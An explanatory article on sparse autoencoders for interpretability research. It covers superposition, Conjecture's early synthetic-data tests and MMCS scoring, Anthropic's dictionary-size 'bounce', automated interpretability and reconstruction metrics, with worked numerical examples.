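# Sparse autoencoders: from recovering known features in synthetic data to tests on language models

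## What problem is a sparse autoencoder meant to solve?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list that the SAE has learned. Researchers hope that each direction on the list stands for one concept the larger network uses, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks work internally. Researchers first tried the method on artificial data and soon after on large commercial language models. They still disagree about how often it finds the right directions.

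A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In many layers, each entry in this vector is the output of one neuron. If every neuron responded to only one concept, researchers could interpret the network by labelling its neurons. Some neurons do, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

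### Concepts as directions

Neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which can involve many neurons. Researchers call such a direction a feature. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", which suggests that there is a direction for gender.

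The evidence is more mixed than that example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on word analogies of this sort but below 30% on a larger analogy benchmark. The survey distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, and the strong form looks false because language models such as GPT-2 small arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

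Whether a concept looks linear also depends on how it is defined. In a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained to distinguish black stones from white were only 62–75% accurate, while those trained to distinguish "my" stones from "yours" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour. An SAE relies on an assumption between the two forms of the hypothesis, that enough of what a network uses is represented as single directions for a list of them to be useful.

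### More features than dimensions

The idea that features are directions doesn't by itself explain why one neuron responds to both citations and Korean. A layer with *n* neurons can have only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the additional concepts by using directions that are not all perpendicular. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, so a high-dimensional space can fit many more than *n* features with little overlap between any two. The remaining overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

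Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a model small enough to show this happening. They invented *N* features. On each input, feature *i* has a value $c_i$, which is 0 with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the *N* values into an activation *x* with only *n* entries, and the transpose of the same matrix reads them back:

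$$x = Wc, \qquad c' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a bias with one number per feature. Column *i* of *W*, written $d_i$, is the direction that stores feature *i*. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *c'* close to *c*, with a heavier penalty for errors on more important features.

Without the ReLU, the model keeps the *n* most important features on perpendicular directions and drops the others, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, it can store more features when the data is sparser. Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active all the time, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all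 five, arranged as a pentagon.

The arithmetic of the pentagon is easy to do by hand. Put five directions of length 1 at angles of 72 degrees, and read each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation, before any bias or ReLU:

| Feature | Direction | Readout when only feature 1 is on | Readout when features 1 and 3 are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.19 |
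| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is on, the ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the two small positive ones. Only feature 1's readout remains, reduced to 0.69. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the method fails because the largest readout belongs to feature 2, which is off.

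So superposition helps only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is on 5% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more are on together in only about 2% of inputs. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the tradeoff exactly for two on/off features in one dimension, each on with probability *p*. If the model drops one feature, its expected squared error is *p*. If it stores both, pointing in opposite directions, it errs only when both are on, and its expected squared error is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.05, dropping one feature gives an error of 0.05 and storing both gives 0.005. The advantage of storing both disappears once the features are on half the time.

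Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, and the model has held up in later and larger studies. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) reran it with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time, and found that it stored more features than it had dimensions at every width they report. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error that are tight when the features are very sparse.

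None of this shows that language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the neat polygons were partly a quirk of their set-up. A polysemantic neuron isn't much evidence by itself either. Shi and colleagues note that if two features lie along perpendicular directions, each lined up with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular.

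### Working backwards

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time trying to avoid polysemantic neurons by building networks without superposition, but eventually abandoned the approach. They trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for context A, the model's prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

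That leaves taking an ordinary trained network and finding its features afterwards. Suppose each activation really is a sum

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i$$

in which the $d_i$ are the fixed directions of the features and the $c_i$ are their values on this input, mostly zero. A researcher can collect as many activations *x* as desired, but sees neither the directions nor the values, and has to work out both.

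Even someone who knew the five pentagon directions could not decode a point in the plane with certainty, because two coordinates are not enough to determine five feature strengths. The activation (1, 0) could be feature 1 at strength 1, or features 2 and 5 together, each at strength 1.62. If we expect few features to be on at once, the first reading is more likely. The same expectation helps us find the directions when we don't know them. If the features mostly fire alone, a plot of many activations shows five spokes running out from the origin, and these roughly give the directions. The spokes blur into a cloud if all the features fire together.

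Sparsity can also mislead. Features 1 and 3 at strength 1 give the same activation as feature 2 at strength 0.62, so a decoder designed to use few active features will return feature 2 even when features 1 and 3 produced the activation. The method assumes that such coincidences are uncommon in the data.

Both halves of the problem are older than language models. Compressed sensing deals with the case where the directions are known. Under suitable conditions on those directions, one can recover *N* values, of which at most *k* are nonzero, from roughly *k* log(*N*/*k*) measurements, so a few hundred numbers might be enough for 10,000 features with 50 active. In sparse coding, which computer scientists call dictionary learning, the directions are unknown too and have to be learned. The dictionary is the full list of learned directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces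 this line of work to Olshausen and Field, who explained the response patterns of cells in the visual system as sparse codes for natural images.

### The autoencoder itself

An SAE is a cheap, approximate way of doing dictionary learning. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of mostly zero numbers, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an activation. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

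$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here *x* is the activation, with *n* entries, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector *f* has *m* entries, where *m* is the SAE's width. Each entry is the output of one latent, a single unit of the SAE. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has one row per latent, which determines what that latent responds to, and the bias $b_e$ sets how strong the response must be to switch the latent on. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one column per latent, and these columns are the dictionary. The SAE subtracts the bias $b_d$ from *x* before encoding and adds it back after decoding.

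Training minimises, on average over a large collection of activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' outputs times a constant *λ* that the researcher picks, so any latent activity increases the loss. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the outputs and lengthening the columns to match.

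We can return to the pentagon with an SAE whose weights are already correct. Its five decoder columns are the five directions, its encoder rows are the same vectors, every entry of $b_e$ is −0.31, and $b_d$ is zero. We give it the input *x* = (1, 0), which is feature 1 at strength 1.

- The encoder's dot products are 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, as in the table.
- Adding the bias gives 0.69, 0, −1.12, −1.12 and 0.
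- The ReLU leaves *f* = (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0).
- The decoder returns 0.69 times the first direction, so $\hat{x}$ = (0.69, 0).
- The squared error is 0.31², or about 0.10. With *λ* = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07, for a loss of about 0.17.

Only the correct latent fired. Further training would increase its output, but not to 1, because with this *λ* the loss is lowest at 0.95. Beyond that point, increasing the output adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. This shrinkage is a side effect of the L1 penalty and one reason people later designed other kinds of SAE.

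The encoder and decoder share their vectors here, but they don't have to. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses the same vectors for both, so that each latent has one unambiguous direction. Bricken and colleagues let them differ, and found that when several latents have similar decoder vectors, their encoder vectors are less similar, which helps the SAE distinguish the latents. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors (1 would mean the same direction).

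Two numbers summarize an SAE. Its width is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations. Researchers choose the width directly and adjust L0 through *λ*, so neither number is a finding about the network. Shi and colleagues repeat a caution from the team behind Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, that an SAE with 30 million latents doesn't show that the network has 30 million features.

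Stronger algorithms for dictionary learning exist. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the network cannot access, whereas an SAE has about the same power as one of the network's own layers. That worry is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later work adopted it without testing it.

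### No list to check against

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines an SAE as fully recovering the features if its latents' outputs equal the features' true values, allowing for a different order and extra latents that stay at zero. Applying this definition requires knowing the true values, but the loss contains only the activation, the reconstruction and the latents' outputs.

Researchers can partially check for a concept they already have in mind by training a linear probe on raw activations. The probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, trained with labels such as whether the text is French. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in a linearly readable form. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, since many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. A probe can also only test for concepts chosen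 in advance, while much of the appeal of an SAE is that it needs no labels and might find concepts nobody thought to look for.

For everything else, researchers use proxy metrics, which are scores that stand in for a quality they cannot measure. Reconstruction error and L0 are the obvious ones. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether their SAE was working but found none satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information needed to describe the SAE and its data, did not in general track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead relied on a combination of reconstruction error, how often the latents fired, reading examples, and toy models in which they knew the true features.

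It is not entirely clear what would count as a feature in a language model. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular. They didn't face this difficulty in their toy model because they had specified its features themselves. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who first tried SAEs on superposition, began with synthetic data whose feature directions they had chosen.

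## How was the method first tested on data with known features?

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published their experiment in December 2022 in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from Conjecture, the AI safety company where all three then worked. They made up vectors to stand in for a network's activations, trained an SAE on them, and compared the directions it learned with the ones they had used to make the data. They thought it quite possible that training would settle on directions that reconstructed the data well but weren't the true ones.

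### Making up the activations

The team drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features, so there were twice as many features as dimensions. To make each synthetic activation, they switched on an average of five features, gave each one a random strength between 0 and 1, and added up the directions, weighted by those strengths.

In a real network some features are presumably much more common than others, and some tend to fire together. The team tried to build in both properties when choosing which features to switch on:

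1. They drew 512 correlated random numbers from a multivariate normal distribution and converted each to a value between 0 and 1.
2. They shrank these values exponentially along the list, so that later features would fire less often than earlier ones.
3. They rescaled the values so that five features would be on at a time, on average.
4. They used each value as the probability of heads for a separate coin flip, and switched on the features whose coins came up heads.

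One reader pointed out a problem with the last step, and the team agreed. Once the probabilities are fixed, the flips are independent, so knowing that feature 1 is on gives no information about feature 2. Some features would still tend to fire together across the dataset if the team drew new probabilities for every activation, but not if they drew them only once. The report's phrase "a single sample" could mean either, so the experiment is weak evidence about how SAEs handle correlated features.

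The autoencoder was nearly the one described above, but without the decoder bias. In the basic experiment it had 512 latents, one for each true feature. The loss, for activations with *n* entries and an SAE with *m* latents, was

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{m}\lVert f\rVert_1$$

Both terms of this loss are averages, whereas Bricken and colleagues later used sums. Multiplying the loss by *n* gives their form, with *λ* = *αn*/*m*. With *n* = 256 entries and *m* = 512 latents, *λ* is half of *α*. Dividing the penalty by the number of latents later caused problems.

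### Scoring the learned directions

Training puts the latents in no particular order, so the team couldn't simply compare latent 1 with feature 1. They introduced a score called mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature, find the learned direction closest to it, then average these best similarities over all the true features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,\cos(d_i, w_j)$$

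Here $d_i$ is the direction of true feature *i*, $w_j$ is the decoder column of latent *j*, and *N* is the number of true features. A perfect dictionary scores 1. A dictionary of random directions still scores above 0, because the best of many random directions will be somewhat close to any given feature. In 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/16, and the highest of 512 such similarities is about 0.19.

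MMCS also has blind spots, which are easiest to see with two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Learned directions | MMCS | Same score, averaged over learned directions | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The third and fourth dictionaries both have an MMCS of 1, even though the third contains a duplicate and the fourth contains a direction that matches neither feature. An SAE could learn thousands of meaningless latents and still score 1, as long as it also learned the true features. The Conjecture team noted the problem with duplicates and planned to look for a better metric.

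The second row shows why it matters which set the score averages over. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) credits MMCS to the Conjecture team but averages over the learned directions, which would give a perfect score to an SAE that found one feature twice and missed the other. *Group-SAE* (2024), which uses the score to compare two SAEs, specifies which set it takes the maximum over.

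In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) use a stricter score that pairs each true feature with a different latent, so one latent can't be counted as a match for two features. But if the SAE has more latents than there are features, the extra latents stay unpaired and still don't affect the score. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger and harder synthetic test, therefore adds a separate "uniqueness" score, which measures the share of latents that track distinct features.

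### What the SAE recovered

The SAE recovered nearly all the true features when the penalty was in the right range, which the Conjecture team found to be about 0.03 to 0.3 for *α*, or 0.015 to 0.15 in terms of *λ*. A weaker penalty left too many latents active, and a stronger one left too few.

Making the dictionary too wide did little harm. With *α* fixed at 0.1, recovery was almost complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, and MMCS fell only slowly beyond that. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a language model has. A researcher could apparently pick a width that was surely too large and still find the features, though mixed in with some redundant latents.

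Wider dictionaries seemed to need larger values of *α*, mostly because the penalty was divided by the width. At 4,096 latents, an *α* of 0.1 corresponds to a *λ* of only 0.006, well below the range that worked at 512 latents. When other researchers removed the division in 2023, the same penalty worked across many widths.

The team also warned that reconstruction error can't be used to judge whether an SAE has found the features. When the penalty was too weak, their SAEs reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the true features are the five pentagon directions from earlier, and an SAE learns just the four directions right, up, left and down. It can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, with at most two latents active, although only one of its directions is a true feature. Only the L1 penalty counts against this dictionary.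 Representing feature 2 at strength 1 takes latent outputs of 0.31 and 0.95, for a total of 1.26, whereas a latent pointing along feature 2 needs an output of only 1.00. If *λ* is close to zero, that difference hardly affects training.

### Choosing the settings without the answers

No one can compute MMCS against the true features of a language model. So the Conjecture team tried three signs of a good penalty and width that don't require knowing those features, and used the synthetic data to check whether the signs indicated the right settings.

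Dead latents were one sign that the dictionary was too wide or the penalty too strong. On the synthetic data, the team counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired for 500 batches. Dead latents almost never appeared when the SAE had no more latents than there were true features. Among the SAEs with no dead latents, the one with the widest dictionary and strongest penalty had exactly as many latents as there were true features and an *α* of 0.177, inside the band where recovery was best.

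The team also looked at how the loss changed as they raised the sparsity penalty *α*. The reconstruction error stayed roughly flat at first, then jumped. The total activity of the latents had a similar plateau before it fell to zero. Recovery was good where the two plateaus overlapped. Dictionaries that were too small had no plateau, since any increase in sparsity hurt the reconstruction. The team found it harder to read the right dictionary width from these plots than the right penalty.

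The last idea was to train SAEs of different widths and measure their agreement by computing MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. Dictionaries can be wrong in many different ways, but two of the right size should both learn the true features and so match each other. If one is too small, it will learn mixtures of features and the match will be worse. If only one is too large, its surplus latents will die or duplicate others, which won't affect MMCS. If both are too large, the smaller one will also have dead latents pointing in arbitrary directions, and these will lower the average. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has the true width.

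The team reported such a peak in the synthetic data, but it is less clean than the argument suggests. One reader thought the highest value on their plot was at half the true width. The reader plausibly suggested that a small dictionary may learn the most common features correctly instead of mixing them, in which case its features will match features in every larger dictionary.

Later work on synthetic data partly supports using agreement between SAEs as a sign of recovery. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, also used 512 features in 256 dimensions, but with 36 active at a time. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active latents on each input and need no L1 penalty. The more closely a latent matched one in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with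 a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE also had a cluster of latents, about 15 in some runs and 5 in others, that matched across the two SAEs without matching any true feature, so agreement does not guarantee recovery. These latents were rarely active, which makes them easier to spot.

Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of the true features on a much smaller problem, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 on their one-to-one measure, and standard ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. Song and colleagues gave the SAEs the correct width, and the TopK ones the correct *k*, which nobody can do with a language model. The test may also have put the ReLU SAEs at a disadvantage, because the feature strengths were negative half the time and a ReLU latent can't output a negative number.

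### The language model plots looked different

The Conjecture team then applied all three checks to a six-layer, 31-million-parameter language model they had trained. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the 1,024 neurons in its second layer. If the synthetic data were a good model of real activations, the plots for the two should have looked alike.

In the language model, dead latents, the loss and agreement between dictionaries did not point to one clear dictionary width. Even the widest dictionary, with 102,400 latents, had no dead ones. If this meant the same thing as in the synthetic data, the layer would have more than 100,000 features. That is over 400 for each dimension of the 256-dimensional vector that the model passes from layer to layer, or 100 per neuron. The loss dropped sharply at a width of about 1,000 and was flat around 32,000, but it had no clear peak to indicate the right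 width. Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, so SAEs of different sizes were mostly learning different directions.

The team asked readers to take the estimate of 100,000 features "with a very heavy pinch of salt". One reason for caution is that their penalty per latent shrank as the dictionary grew, which may have kept some latents active that would have died under a constant penalty. In another layer, dead latents did appear at a width of around 10,000, and the team didn't know why.

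They listed several possible explanations for the mismatch. The SAEs might have been too narrow or trained for too short a time. The synthetic data might have been unrealistic, with too few features, the wrong correlations or frequencies, no background noise, or directions with many negative entries when the outputs of these neurons are mostly positive. All of these problems are fixable. The remaining, more worrying possibility is that a language model has no consistent true features, and that what we would call one feature is a spread of directions. In that case a better SAE would not help, because there would be no list of directions to recover.

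Readers thought the synthetic problem was too easy. Charlie Steiner said that twice as many features as dimensions was too few, and Tom Lieberum's team agreed that the ratio was very favorable. A rough calculation supports them. If we read off one feature with a dot product, as in the pentagon example, the other active features shift the result by only about 0.08, compared with a typical feature strength of 0.5. In the pentagon, a single other feature can shift it by 0.81. The Conjecture team accepted that real networks probably have much stronger interference, and that this probably explained a lot of the mismatch.

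Ryan Greenblatt asked why the team had placed the features by hand when they could have trained a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues and tried to extract the features from it. The team replied that random directions in 256 dimensions are already spread out about as well as a trained model would spread them, so training one hadn't seemed worth the extra effort. Greenblatt also suggested training a network to *compute* with features in superposition, where the real features would still be known. The team liked this as a middle ground between synthetic data and language models. They had no principled reason for giving all the features the same range of strengths.

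Another reader proposed running the method on data that clearly doesn't contain many features, such as a dozen clusters or random points in a square, to see whether it would find them anyway. I think this objection is the most fundamental, because the original experiment could only show that an SAE finds features when they exist. Whether they exist in a language model is part of the question, so to trust an SAE there, we also need to know what it returns when they don't. The team said they would be curious to see the results.

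### A smaller model and a closer match

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to the problem in early 2023 and changed both the synthetic data and the language model they were comparing. Their slides, in *Minor sparse coding update*, describe synthetic data with eight times as many features as dimensions, and with frequencies that fell off as a power law instead of exponentially. The new, tiny language model still had six layers, but it passed a vector of only 16 numbers between them, and the layer they studied had 64 neurons.

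This time the plots looked much more alike. The team very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, and they estimated from a labelled sample that about 600 latents had an easily recognisable meaning. One fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on commas after numbers, and another on Greek letters. They published a sample of 31 latents, marking six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic and one as possibly dead. A few others also look doubtful, such as one for both the token "rational" and the concept of terrorism.

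They suspected that the original mismatch came mainly from badly undertrained SAEs. That may be right, but they had changed the model, the ratio of features to dimensions and the frequencies at the same time, so we can't tell which change improved the match. They also dropped the loss plateau check because their way of combining the two losses had made the plots hard to interpret.

*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated the synthetic result in June 2023 and released the code. The original team's code was proprietary, so they could not release it. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the result.

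A second replication two weeks later covered the language model half, using a transformer with a 32-dimensional vector between layers and 128 neurons in each. It measured how well each latent matched across dictionaries, as Lieberum's team had asked to see, as well as the average. Some latents had a nearly identical partner in the larger dictionaries, while the others had a cosine similarity of around 0.25 to 0.4 with their best match, about what random directions would give. Most latents had a close partner at a width of 512 but not at 2,048, although the total number with one was higher at 2,048. A middling MMCS can therefore come from a mix of directions that SAEs find reliably and many latents that mean nothing. Longer training improved the agreement, but so slowly that the replicators couldn't say whether undertraining was the whole explanation.

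In a later comment on the original report, Sharkey was reasonably happy with how it had turned out and guessed that it had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. But he called dividing the penalty by the width "pretty silly" and the language model results underwhelming. He also wished he hadn't published the figure of 100,000 features, because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings. He doubted that SAEs find the features that matter most to how a network functions, because they find directions that can be separated in the activations, which aren't necessarily the units the network uses. He thought these directions were probably too fine-grained. The synthetic experiment couldn't have revealed this, because its made-up activations didn't come from a network that used them.

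### Anthropic's "bounce"

In spring 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team was stuck on the same problem of how many latents to use. A dictionary with too few latents misses features, and one with too many may split a true feature into several. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of the team's informal research notes, proposes a way both to choose the number and to define a feature. It suggests that the features may be whatever gives the most compact description of the activations.

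The team wrote the activations as a product *A* = *SD*, where *D* is the dictionary and *S* holds the sparse code for every activation, and measured how much information it takes to write down *S* and *D*. They sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and assigned more bits to entries in rarer bins. If 99% of the entries in *S* are zero, each zero takes only about 0.015 bits, whereas a value that turns up once in 10,000 entries takes about 13. A sparse code therefore needs few bits. A larger dictionary takes more bits to write down, but it may make up for this by making the code sparser.

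They tested this measure on synthetic data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They varied the L1 penalty and the dictionary size, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. As the dictionary grew towards the true number of features, the solutions had less error for the same amount of information. Past that number, they got worse again. They called this turning point a "bounce". The solutions with the best tradeoff had the correct number of features and the highest MMCS.

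The experiment used a classical dictionary learning algorithm, not an SAE. The team had found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to their settings. The bounce is therefore evidence about the data and the measure, but it doesn't show that an SAE would find the right solution.

A bounce in a language model's activations would have meant that some particular number of directions described the activations better than either more or fewer, so the right width would be a fact about the network and not just the researcher's choice. Anthropic thought it would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to be found. I would be cautious about that conclusion, because an economical description of the activations need not be the one the network uses. The synthetic test also only covered data that had a true number of features, so it leaves open whether data without one could also produce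 a bounce.

In a comment on Conjecture's report, an Anthropic researcher wrote that the team saw clear bends in the loss curves on synthetic data but hadn't yet found any on real data. When Bricken and colleagues studied a language model later in 2023, they did not end up relying on total information either.

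## How did reconstruction and sparsity become the main scores?

Total information failed as a score for language model SAEs because it could favor SAEs that were hardly sparse. Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE with hundreds of latents active at once and low reconstruction error sometimes had lower total information than a sparser SAE with higher error. They instead relied on reading examples, measuring firing rates and reconstruction error, and studying toy models.

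Most of these checks were hard to turn into a score. Some latents looked meaningless until someone studied them closely. In the team's main SAE, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired in 100 million examples and another 292 fired less than once in a million, but the team didn't know what firing rates to expect from the others. Toy models could provide evidence for the method in general, but not for a particular SAE. Only reconstruction error gave a number that anyone could compute for any SAE.

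### Scoring latents one at a time

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement most. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated how interpretable latents and neurons were without knowing which was which. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning if we look only at the text that activates them most strongly, so Jermyn saw examples from across each unit's range of activity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

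Latents were less clear when they fired weakly. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. It accounted for 98% of the tokens that strongly activated the Arabic latent, but only 25% of those that barely activated it. The team thought this might mean that some latents point slightly away from the right direction.

Jermyn's ratings covered just 162 latents and neurons, so researchers wanted a way to automate the job. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had already used language models to explain neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied their method to SAEs trained on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. It works as follows:

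1. Record the latent's output on each token of 50,000 text fragments, and rescale the outputs to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest outputs, and ask it to explain when the latent fires.
3. Give GPT-3.5 this explanation and ten other fragments, five that strongly activate the latent and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the output on every token.
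4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. This is the latent's automated interpretability score.

GPT-4 described one latent as firing on the letter W and words beginning with it, and this explanation scored 0.55. Its explanation for another latent, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so that explanation was useless.

In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored well above individual neurons, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the latents there are better explained by their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown.

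Bricken and colleagues ran a similar test with Anthropic's Claude, which also predicted the activations of latents better than those of neurons. They then gave Claude an explanation and asked whether the latent would make a particular next token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. SAE training never uses the model's output, so this is better evidence that the latents are related to how the model works.

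All these tests score one latent at a time, so an SAE could do very well on them while missing most of what the network represents. Cunningham and colleagues found that latents in small dictionaries were about as interpretable as those in large ones, even though the small dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of how much the latents cover together.

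### Measuring how much the SAE captures

The simplest such measure is explained variance, which compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. Some papers report the unexplained share instead, under the name normalized error.

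Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, but a language model may depend heavily on a direction along which its activations hardly vary. To account for this, researchers splice the SAE into the model, replacing each activation with its reconstruction and letting the later layers run as usual. They then measure the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The usual summary is the loss recovered:

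$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zeroed}}$ is the loss when every entry of the activation is set to zero. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advised treating both figures with great caution, partly because each further percentage point probably takes more latents than the last.

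The percentage can also make an SAE look much better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 when intact, 3.2 with the SAE spliced in, and 10 with the layer zeroed. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/7, or 97%. But a rise of 0.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token 18% less probability, which may be a large loss of capability. If zeroing the layer raised the loss only to 4, the same SAE would score 80%.

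In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The percentage was so high because the SAE replaced the residual stream, the vector that a model passes from layer to layer, and zeroing that vector destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far. Bricken and colleagues replaced only the neuron outputs of a one-layer model. Zeroing those does less damage, so their 79% isn't comparable with the 98.2%.

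Cunningham and colleagues reported the change without a baseline. Splicing an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) from 25 to 40. The loss therefore rose by 0.47, so the SAE lost a lot of information the model needed.

### The trade-off curve

A reconstruction score means little without the L0, because an SAE with almost no sparsity penalty can reconstruct nearly everything by using many latents at once. Researchers therefore train several SAEs with the same width but different penalties, and plot each one's reconstruction score against its L0. The resulting curve shows how accurately a method can reconstruct the input at each level of sparsity.

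One SAE clearly beats another if it is better on one axis and no worse on the other. For example, an SAE with 40 active latents and 96% of the loss recovered beats one with 60 active latents and 95%. If the second SAE recovered 98%, neither would win, and the choice would depend on how much we value sparsity. A training method is a "Pareto improvement" on another if it gives a more accurate reconstruction at every L0.

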